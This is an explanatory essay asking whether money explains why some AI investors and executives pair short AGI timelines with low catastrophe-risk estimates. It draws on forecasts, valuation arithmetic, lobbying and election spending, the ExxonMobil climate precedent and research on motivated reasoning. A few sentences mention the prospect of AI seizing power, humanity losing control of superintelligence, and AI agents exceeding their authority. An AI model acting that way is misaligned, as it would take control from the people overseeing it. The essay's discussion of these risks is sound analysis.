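# Do Commercial Incentives Explain Short AI Timelines Paired with Low Risk Estimates?

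## Short timelines, low risk estimates and the money at stake

Some of the people building and financing artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to surpass humans within a few years, or think it already has. Some of them also say it carries almost no risk of catastrophe. Nobody has experience controlling a machine more capable than its makers, so one might expect the people who think such a machine is close to be the most worried about it.

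Critics of the industry attribute the combination of short timelines and low risk estimates to money. They argue that predicting an early date attracts investors, that a low risk estimate keeps regulators away, and that the people making these forecasts usually own shares in AI companies. Defenders reply that the industry's leaders mean what they say, and that many of them held these views before there was much money in the field. The optimists may also be right, since a very capable machine could turn out to be very obedient.

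### What the estimates measure

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and a short timeline puts that within about ten years. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, which can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

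Those answers are three years old, and forecasts have generally moved earlier, but the gap between those answers and the industry's own dates is still wide. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, expect AGI within one to four years. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, thinks society may already have entered an AGI era (Achiam and Jaffee 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*). Others talk about superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, which means AI far more capable than any human.

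A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people who give the same number can still disagree considerably if they have different periods in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has put the chance of extinction at roughly 10% to 20% within thirty years, according to the writer Andrew Doyle. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI developer Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. If the danger were the same every year, 10% per decade would compound to about 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³), and Hinton's range would equal about 3.5% to 7% per decade.

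The figure is smaller still over shorter periods. If the risk is spread evenly over time, Hinton's range works out at roughly 1.4% to 3% for the four years or so to the end of 2030, so someone who says that AI will not end the world by then contradicts him less than it seems. The even spread is a simplification. Most of the danger would come after very powerful AI arrived, so the near-term share of the risk should be higher for someone with a short timeline and lower for someone with a long one.

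The estimates also cover different outcomes. Hinton's figure is for extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. According to the news site Semafor's summary, the dangers in his January 2026 essay range from AI seizing power to autocratic states using it for repression and individuals making biological weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Amodei's range as 10% to 25% but described it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower event than things going "really, really badly".

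Finally, an estimate may concern the models on sale today or the ones that companies hope to build. A developer can truthfully say that its current product could not cause a catastrophe while its chief executive worries about later models. Some warnings are also conditional. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without better alignment (methods of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). Axios quotes no figure from him for how likely that condition is, so readers cannot convert his forecast into a p(doom).

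Timelines and risk estimates are connected, and a little arithmetic makes the puzzle more exact. Leaving aside harm from weaker systems, the chance of an AI catastrophe by a given year is

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI arrives) × P(catastrophe, given that AGI arrives).

A sceptic who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does arrive, puts the overall risk at 1%. An enthusiast who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 and also puts the risk at 1% must think that AGI, if it arrives, has only about a 1.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The sceptic can be relaxed about the near future without knowing anything about how to control AGI, but the enthusiast needs a reason to believe that AGI itself is safe. Critics suspect that people hold this belief because of the money at stake.

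### Who holds which view

Among prominent investors, Marc Andreessen fits the pattern best. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. On Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026, he said AGI had already arrived, a claim quoted in the headline of Hale (2026), *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*. According to his firm's summary of the conversation, Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, he believes the long-term impact will be "overwhelmingly positive".

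Andreessen was similarly optimistic in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast from his firm. He argued that fears of existential catastrophe were misplaced and that open markets, rather than regulation, should shape AI's future. He reasoned that a machine is not alive and so has no wish to kill anyone. Fudzilla's *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023) quoted his claim that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". Machines have become more capable since then, and Andreessen now credits them with general intelligence, but he is just as optimistic.

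Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, fits the low risk estimates but not the short timelines. In September 2026 he said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and in July he called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense" (Hong 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*). The July remark is a much stronger claim because it has no time limit, while the September one covers only about four years. Huang also wants governments to rely on existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI (Revell 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*).

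Huang, however, does not commit to a firm date for AGI, a milestone he dismisses in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. He calls safety "paramount", and Nvidia released software in September to stop AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) from exceeding their authority. He thinks governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" but not hypothetical harm. Hong points out that full-speed development sells Nvidia's chips, and that a turn to security against rogue agents would sell them too.

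Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has short timelines, but it is less clear that he considers the risk low. In June 2026 Son said that superintelligence was coming "in the next two years", according to Quartz (2026). This is a bolder forecast than predicting AGI by then, since Son has described superintelligence as ten thousand times smarter than a human. In October, however, he warned an audience in Kyoto that superintelligence could turn "super dangerous" if the wrong people had it, and he urged governments to trust one another enough to keep it under control. *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be* (Constantin, 2026) treats this as a rare note of caution from him. Son gave no probability for the danger, and his warning was about who holds the technology rather than about it escaping everyone's control.

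Of these three well-known backers, only one clearly pairs a very short timeline with a dismissal of the risk. Several of the people closest to the technology pair a short timeline with a high risk estimate. According to Semafor, Amodei thinks world-transforming AI could be two years away. He puts the risk at 10% to 25%. Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Huang complained in September of the "doomsday narratives" coming from Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman's statements have varied over the years.

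Low risk estimates are hard to explain by income alone. Amodei has as large a stake in AI as almost anyone, so if a stake were enough to produce a low estimate, his would be low. Any explanation has to account for this disagreement within the industry. Perhaps different businesses reward different messages, or perhaps money matters less than the critics think.

### The size of the stakes

The sums at stake are large enough to tempt people. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, after warning of existential risks from AI in its S-1, the filing that US law requires before such a sale. Weeks earlier, Axios reported that the sale could value the company at $2 trillion. SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for about 13% of the company. Constantin notes that the last $10 billion came from the largest sale on record of high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because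 the borrower is riskier. Son, SoftBank's CEO, wants far more investment and says that meeting demand for AI would take $5 trillion a year globally (Associated Press, *SoftBank Group's CEO says $5 trillion a year needed globally*, 2026). Employees have money at stake too, because AI labs commonly pay staff partly in shares. These shares usually vest over several years, which means that the employee comes to own them in instalments. A hypothetical employee with 50,000 shares worth $80 each would hold $4 million, and would lose $400,000 if the price fell by 10%.

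### Four ways to reach the same estimate

We can't tell how people came to hold a belief, or whether they hold it at all, just from the fact that they stand to gain from it. Suppose the founder of an AI company tells investors, "AGI in three years, risk under 1%." That statement could have several quite different explanations.

She may not believe the estimates she gives. She might privately expect AGI in fifteen years, or put the risk at 10%, but say otherwise because the truth would lose her funding or bring in regulators. This is strategic misreporting, in which commercial incentives change what someone says but not what they believe.

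Son has said that he publicly gave a later date for superintelligence than the one he believed, the opposite of what critics would predict. In 2024 he said it would come within ten years, but in June 2026 he told an interviewer that he had really been thinking of four, as Quartz reports. He had tried to be conservative because people would be shocked, according to an account of the same interview on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *“超级智能”两年内到来？* (2026). Four years from 2024 and two years from 2026 both lead to 2028, so by his own account his private date has hardly changed, while his public one is now six years earlier. The only evidence for what he thought in 2024 is his own word, and the story makes him look prescient. Still, it is a reason not to assume that anyone who shades a forecast makes it earlier, since an investor may also gain from sounding sober.

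Or the founder may believe every word, but partly because it suits her. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. She searches for the weak step in any argument that AGI would be dangerous, and usually finds one, but accepts arguments that it would be safe without the same scrutiny. She lies to no one, and each judgment seems reasonable to her when she makes it. Her private notes would match her speeches, so looking for contradictions is unlikely to reveal the bias.

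A third possibility is that she became a founder because she already thought this way. As a student, she concluded that AGI was near and could be made safe, so she started a company. Classmates who thought it was far off went into other work, and those who thought it would probably be deadly declined to build it. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind.

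Selection can be powerful even when it is far from complete. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 put the risk below 1% and 800 put it higher. If half of the first group take jobs at AI labs and only a tenth of the second do, the labs employ 100 optimists and 80 others. Optimists are then 56% of the staff, compared with 20% of the field. An outsider who compared the labs with the rest of the field might conclude that lab salaries had changed people's minds, and would be wrong. (The same process could fill a lab with worried people, if they joined in the hope of making the technology safer.)

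The last possibility is that she has looked at the evidence and it supports her view. Optimists do offer reasons, which can be good or bad whoever offers them. Huang compares AI to cars, which became safer as they advanced. Andreessen argues that machines have no desires, and his investments have no bearing on whether that argument is sound. Amodei's argument on the other side, that AI is unpredictable, should be judged the same way.

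Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. Such disagreement is to be expected when evidence is thin, which is also when wishes and prior convictions have more influence on people's conclusions. A colleague's different answer therefore doesn't prove that the founder has been careless or dishonest.

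Her timeline and her risk estimate may have different explanations. She may have believed in the three-year date before she had a company and arrived at the 1% only afterwards, when a higher estimate would have meant thinking badly of her own work. She may even think the risk is 3% and tell investors it is 1%.

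## The charge that developers and investors say what pays

A founder who privately puts the risk at 3% but tells her investors 1% is misreporting for gain. This is the most serious explanation for her estimate, and proving it would take evidence that she believes something other than what she says. Most of the published case is about motive, and it is strong on who profits from a near date or a low risk estimate, and how.

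### How a near date raises money

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". The institute means that people can use the promise of a machine able to solve nearly any problem to put AGI ahead of every other use of money and to excuse almost any harm along the way. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he said, people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. On this view, the world should build more data centers and hope that AGI finds the answer.

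The argument is much weaker if AGI is fifty years away. According to the institute, developers constantly present AGI as close, which keeps investors paying for chips and data centers.

Those investors are paying for revenue that mostly does not exist yet. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by a group that wants tighter rules on political money, puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each as of September. The whole American AI market took in about $41 billion in 2025, so the two companies together were worth nearly fifty times that amount. By some measures the market has already passed $100 billion in 2026, which still leaves the ratio at about twenty.

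A near date helps to justify such prices, because investors discount money that arrives later. Suppose that AGI will be worth X to a company on the day it arrives, T years from now, and that investors want a yearly return of r. If q is the chance that a government blocks the product, then

value today = (1 − q) × X ÷ (1 + r)^T.

This example sets X at $1 trillion and r at 20%, and ignores q for now. If AGI is three years away, the prospect is worth about $579 billion today. If it is fifteen years away, the prospect is worth about $65 billion, roughly a ninth as much. A founder who persuades investors of the earlier date can sell them the same shares for far more, and everyone who already owns shares also gains. Venture funds have another reason to prefer the earlier date, since they usually have about ten years to pay back their own investors.

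Some documented conduct fits this account. Masayoshi Son pairs his two-year forecast for superintelligence with a call for enormous investment, some of which SoftBank has to borrow. The AI Now Institute points to a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to create $100 billion in profits. It also cites Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI and which investors valued at $30 billion less than a year after he left.

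Short timelines can appeal to recruits as well as investors. An engineer paid partly in shares will accept less cash if she expects AGI in three years, for the same reason that an investor will pay more for the shares. The prospect of AGI may also attract people who want to be present for a historic event. This is plausible, but recruiters make such pitches in private and there is little public record of them.

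A forecast can also attract investors who think it is probably wrong. A fund that sees only a 5% chance of a hundredfold return still expects five times its money back on average, so it may buy a stake in case the founder is right. The AI Now Institute describes a related pressure, the idea that if one company does not achieve AGI, another will. Once one lab announces a near date for AGI, investors in its rivals have to consider what happens if they hold back.

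None of this shows that the dates are false, since a true forecast raises money as well as an invented one. The AI Now Institute also thinks that the industry oversells its technology, and cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers said that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is old for this field, and other people's doubts about a forecast can't show that the forecaster shared them.

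### How a low risk estimate keeps permission to build

The other half of the charge is older and has better precedents. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares AI developers with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that rejected climate concerns "despite knowing better". Yampolskiy argues that developers' careers, reputations and stock options depend on building AI without obstruction, and that they fear any concession on safety could lead to extra costs, a slowdown or even a ban. He writes that any ethics panel would flag this conflict of interest.

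The charge mixes two accusations, lying and self-deception. The oil executives in the comparison said things they knew were false, whereas a developer who finds it hard to accept that her product is unsafe may be deceiving only herself. Yampolskiy also calls the sceptics smart and ethical people, which suggests he is not accusing them of lying. The argument from incentives also applies to safety researchers, whose grants and reputations depend on the danger being real.

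Yampolskiy takes a useful distinction from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Intellectual skepticism aims to understand a question better, while politicized skepticism has another aim, such as preventing regulation. In 2018 Baum applied this distinction to doubts about superintelligence. He warned that AI companies could copy the tobacco industry's strategy, developed in the 1950s, of presenting the science as unsettled so that governments would delay regulation. He thought superintelligence would suit this strategy unusually well because nobody can run a decisive experiment on a machine that does not exist, and many of the experts best placed to judge the danger work for the companies that might cause it.

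Baum was describing a possibility. He found no one politicizing doubt about superintelligence on the scale seen with tobacco or climate change, and noted that the doubters weren't running advertising campaigns. He cited a survey of 45 AGI projects, of which only two dismissed the risks. He also saw that a company might instead profess concern to look responsible.

A low risk estimate could help a company in several ways. Under a licensing system, officials could refuse to let it release a model, so the company would like legislators to think that officials will never need to. If a developer is liable for any disaster it causes, its insurers, lenders and shareholders will want to know how likely a disaster is, and a low estimate makes the company cheaper to finance.

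Delay is expensive even if permission eventually comes. In the formula above, one extra year at a 20% return reduces the value of AGI by a sixth. Delay would hurt Nvidia sooner than the labs, because Nvidia sells chips for data centers under construction now. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Jensen Huang gave his 0% estimate only weeks after saying that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

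The two remarks are compatible, since a person can think both that a careless lab should slow down and that the world will survive until 2030. But the estimate of zero is more convenient for a company that sells chips. Huang makes the same kind of inference about other AI leaders when he attributes their warnings to hidden motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). If a financial interest is enough to discredit their high estimates, it also discredits his estimate of zero.

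Public opposition is harder to reduce with a low p(doom), because most people who oppose data centers do so for reasons other than extinction risk. In November 2026, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed data centers in their area, mostly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life.

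### What investors have spent

The venture capital industry's first big fight over AI risk was in California in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In August, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body, wrote to the state assembly that it shared the goal of safe AI but thought the bill would stifle innovation and harm the state's economy (NVCA, 2024). A month later it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

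Andreessen Horowitz, which then had over $35 billion in committed capital, sent its own letter. The firm called the bill's purpose laudable but warned of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" to a competitive industry. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a critic's account of the campaign, the firm also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and urged voters to oppose the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls the firm's campaign especially public and confrontational.

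After Newsom vetoed the bill, Marc Andreessen thanked him for siding with "economic growth, and freedom to compute" (Roll Call, 2024). By December, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm and one of the bill's loudest opponents, said in an interview that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*).

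People with money at stake campaigned openly against the bill, which fits the charge in part. Lovely accuses Andreessen Horowitz of repeatedly spreading untruths to kill it. If he is right, the firm was willing to mislead people for gain, but that would not show that its partners privately fear AI. In their letters, investors appealed mainly to innovation, investment and American leadership. Members of Congress doubted the danger itself more explicitly in a letter quoted by Roll Call, complaining that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected already demonstrable harms such as deepfakes.

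The sums grew when the fight moved to Washington. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. It copied a method that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge reserve of money, then rewarding allies and punishing opponents in both parties.

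The main committee had raised $75.54 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. More than 99% of it came from four people: Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz, who had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who had given $12.5 million each. In April, the network announced a total of over $140 million, including affiliated groups (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

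Such donations can be a good investment. The $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz equals about 0.14% of the capital their firm reported in 2024. Not all of that capital is in AI, and the founders keep only part of any profit, but even a small effect on the value of the firm's companies could repay them. According to CNBC (2026), the donors hoped to influence the AI bills Congress was developing.

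A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and is also partly funded by AI money. Its nonprofit arm had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

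The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost.

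*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million over the whole cycle. The side that wants light regulation spent $27.9 million, and committees that favor safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million, about 61% of the total. (Stan gives a total of $79 million from a different tracker.) The Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and investors also combines both camps, so not all of that money supported light regulation.

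Lobbying shows a similar mixture. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent another $5.9 million (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The head of one advocacy group told POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation, but not all of the election spending was, and POGO notes that some of the companies favor more oversight.

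Spending of this kind is good evidence that investors care about the rules, but much weaker evidence about whether they are honest. A billionaire who sincerely believes that AI will save lives and that regulation will delay it would have good reason to spend the same money.

### The ExxonMobil precedent

To show that a company misreported a risk, someone has to compare what it said in public with what it knew. The most precise study of this kind is *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, which Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes published in *Science* in 2023. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by scientists at Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 testable forecasts of global temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 forecasts, usually with outside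 collaborators.

The researchers compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They counted it as accurate if the forecast and observed trends differed by no more than the margin of error (the 95% confidence interval of the difference included zero). Ten of the 16 passed (63%). A forecast from a sound climate model can still fail this test if its author misjudged future emissions, so the researchers also measured warming relative to the change in the forces that drive it, mainly carbon dioxide. On that measure, 12 of the 16 passed. Counting each graph or table once, instead of each scenario, raised the best result to 10 out of 12 (83%), the top of the study's headline range of 63% to 83%.

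They also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its error with the error of assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one less accurate than the no-warming assumption scores below zero. The company's forecasts averaged 67%, and those from its own models averaged 72% or 75%, depending on the measure. Independent academic and government models averaged 69%. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in the independent models.

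Meanwhile the company told the public that nobody could know. An internal memo from 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". The company's own forecasts had an uncertainty of about 21%, not much more than the 16% in academic forecasts, and none of them allowed for the possibility that humans would cause no warming.

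Supran and Oreskes have interests of their own. The paper discloses that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for divestment, and Supran and colleagues had a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund. But the forecasts and the temperatures are on record, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the comparison. Five of the twelve documents were published papers, so the company did not hide all of its research, but its executives' speeches contradicted its scientists' work.

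The Exxon precedent shows that a large company can understand a danger well and still deny it for decades, but it is less clear how far the comparison applies to AI. Climate forecasts can be checked against temperatures every year, while no comparable record exists for checking a p(doom). Exxon's scientists also agreed with most of their colleagues outside the company, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, so an executive with a low estimate can find respectable experts who share it. Showing the same kind of denial in AI would require internal documents in which the people who publicly dismiss the danger take it seriously.

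The oil case also covers only the low risk estimates, not the short timelines. Exxon wanted people to think that its product was harmless, but it did not need to convince investors that the product was about to transform the world. An AI company that does both has to make the two claims believable together, which Exxon never had to do.

### Whether one speaker can profit from both claims

When a founder tells investors that her product will soon replace most office workers, legislators can hear it too. In the formula, a near date reduces T but may increase q, the chance that a government steps in. With the numbers used earlier, the founder still gains from claiming a near date. Moving AGI from fifteen years away to three multiplies its value by about nine, so the chance of a ban would have to reach 89% before she was worse off. The real threshold is lower, because investors would not fully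 believe her and governments can also take measures short of a ban.

A founder's company gets the investment that her forecast attracts, while any regulation the forecast provokes also falls on her competitors. Each founder can therefore gain from predicting an early date even if the industry as a whole would be better off with later ones. Companies can then share the expense of repairing the political damage, which is roughly the purpose of an industry super PAC.

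A speaker can get around the conflict by speaking differently to different audiences, as long as the emphasis changes and the figures don't. Someone can talk to investors about superintelligence and to a state assembly about startups and jobs without giving either a false estimate. Contradictory estimates are riskier, because investors and officials read the same news. Andreessen said on one of the world's most popular podcasts that AGI had arrived, and he is just as public about his optimism about its effects. For him, combining the two views resolves the conflict, because it presents the technology as powerful enough to be worth buying and safe enough to leave unregulated. Sam Altman's request to the US Senate in 2023 for licensing of powerful models fits the charge less well.

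Failed predictions should make everyone more cautious, and sometimes they have. Britain cut its funding for AI after a 1973 review found that the field had failed to deliver on its promises. In the 1980s, according to the AI Now Institute, the US government spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative with similarly grand aims, and it failed even by its own standards. After such disappointments, many AI researchers avoided talking about human-level machines, partly to protect the field's reputation and funding. The desire for money can evidently lead people to give long timelines as well as short ones.

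A vague milestone gives forecasters some protection if they are wrong. The institute complains that neither AGI nor its timing is defined clearly enough for anyone to dispute the forecasts. Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human around the end of 2025. Whether he was wrong depends on what "smarter" means, and his AI company is still in business as part of SpaceX. An early investor may also have sold her shares before the forecast date.

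The charge fits some people better than others. Huang has chips to sell this year, so he benefits more from a low risk estimate, which helps keep his customers building, than from any particular date for AGI. Andreessen's firm needs its companies to be valuable and lightly regulated, and he argues that AI is valuable and should be lightly regulated. The charge fits Anthropic worst, because the company has raised enormous sums while its chief executive pairs a short timeline with a high risk estimate and helps pay for a campaign for tighter rules. Critics can reply that warnings are good for business too, but if reassurance and alarm both count as proof of a sales pitch, nothing an AI company says could count against the charge.

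## The charge that sincere estimates are bent by self-interest

Critics who accuse a developer of motivated reasoning need a reason to believe that self-interest changes people's sincere opinions enough to matter. Unlike critics who accuse her of lying, they don't have to show that she privately believes something else. Psychologists and economists have studied the effect of self-interest on opinions for decades, mostly in people with no connection to AI.

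### How a welcome conclusion comes to look well supported

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished between wanting the right answer, whatever it is, and wanting a particular answer. According to Kunda, people who want a particular answer try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the answer only if they succeed. They don't notice that their wishes guided which memories and rules they used, or that they might have built an equally good case for the opposite answer.

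A researcher at an AI lab might have to judge whether an alignment method she has spent two years on will keep a future model honest. If it works, the lab can release the model and her shares will gain value; otherwise, she has wasted those two years.

She begins with whatever evidence comes to mind. Kunda describes an experiment in which psychologists led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way. When asked about their own past, the first group recalled more examples of introverted behavior, and recalled them sooner. The researcher may likewise think first of the models that her method fixed. Kunda's theory is mainly about memory, but people also choose which new information to look for. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, cites a study in which far more investors looked up their portfolios online on days when the market had risen. A researcher with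 the same habit would run the tests she expected her method to pass.

When the results come in, she may examine the bad ones more closely than the good ones. Suppose the method passes ten tests and fails ten. She looks for flaws only in the failed tests, finds real ones in four, and discards those four. Her record is now ten passes out of sixteen, or about 63% instead of 50%, and she could defend every decision she made. Bénabou describes two experiments that found a similar asymmetry. Participants received several rounds of objective information about how their IQ ranked against other people's. They changed their minds too little after bad news, and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. The asymmetry disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect a participant's intelligence.

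She also has to decide when she has tested enough. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues emphasise this step, arguing that people follow much the same line of thought whatever they want to believe, but stop at different points. Kunda thought that wishes could also change which arguments people consider, but stopping early can badly bias a conclusion even when they don't. If a method that doesn't work has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and the researcher keeps trying new tests until it passes, it will pass within five tests 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

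Vague terms give a researcher more freedom to reach the estimate she prefers. In a study that Kunda reviews, people were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as "sensitive" when they could choose their own definition than when the psychologists supplied one. "Aligned", "safe" and "AGI" are at least as vague, so a researcher who hopes AGI is near can interpret the term in a way that supports a short timeline. A safety researcher could reach the opposite conclusions in the same way.

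Motivated reasoning has limits. When extraverts heard that introversion was an advantage, they rated themselves as somewhat less extraverted, but still as far more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. As Kunda put it, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". A researcher who watches her method fail every test will probably admit that it failed. But nobody can yet test an alignment method on a superintelligence, so her wishes can have more influence on whether she thinks it would work there.

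Money may not be the strongest motive. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had people do a boring task, then paid some of them to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who had not lied rated the task −0.45 on average, those paid $1 to lie rated it 1.35, and those paid $20 rated it about −0.05. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, whereas people paid $1 needed another reason and decided that they had meant what they said.

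Kunda reports that later research traced the effect to a threat to people's self-image, which arises when they have freely chosen to do something bad or foolish. An engineer who chooses to build a dangerous machine faces that threat whatever her shares are worth. The experiment is even slight evidence that choosing the work freely might distort her beliefs more than a high salary would.

In the 1970s, critics pointed out that most of the early evidence for self-interested bias could be explained without self-interest, because people may reach flattering conclusions that fit what they already believed. The same could be true at AI labs, whose staff may have been optimists before they applied. To rule this out, an experimenter has to assign interests at random.

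### What happens when people get their interests at random

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) did this with a lawsuit in *Creating Convergence*. They gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Before bargaining, the students guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages awarded, and earned a reward if they came close. The judge had awarded $30,560.

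In the 26 pairs who bargained without further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'. The students had no reason to misstate their guesses, since a guess earned money only if it was accurate. Both sides paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, but 35% of these pairs still failed to settle within half an hour.

The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, and 4% of the pairs failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. If AI researchers are similar, a lab would get better estimates by making its staff write down how their method could fail than by warning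 them about motivated reasoning.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, traced the bias to people evaluating information selectively. In a 1995 version of the lawsuit experiment, some participants learned their role before reading the case and others only afterwards. Those who knew their role beforehand were less likely to settle, which suggests that the bias arises while people read.

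This result has held up only in part. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role first, but the effect was much smaller. When they statistically compared the original finding with no effect, the comparison favored no effect, though they still call the replication a success. The bias in people's judgments held up better than its influence on settlements, at about half its original size.

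Expertise seems to offer limited protection against this bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a similar experiment with 468 students from twelve American law schools, note that earlier studies had found lawyers overconfident and self-serving when they represented a side. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article about settling lawsuits, reports a similar effect among psychologists who assess how dangerous criminal defendants are. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defense, even though the facts of the case were the same. A safety evaluator on a lab's payroll is in much the same position as these psychologists. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says that scientists, too, sometimes evaluate evidence in ways that favor the conclusions they find exciting.

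The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from competitive debating, where organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. After 15 minutes of preparation, just before speaking, the debaters estimated the probability that various factual statements were true. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement concerned how many British people saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's border-free area.

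After those 15 minutes, debaters rated factual claims that helped their side as more likely to be true than their opponents did, by an average of 7.2 percentage points. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. There was no clear bias in a third measure, how they divided money between charities. An hour of listening to the other side did little to bring the debaters together. After the debate, the gap on the facts was 5.1 points and the gap in confidence was 7.9.

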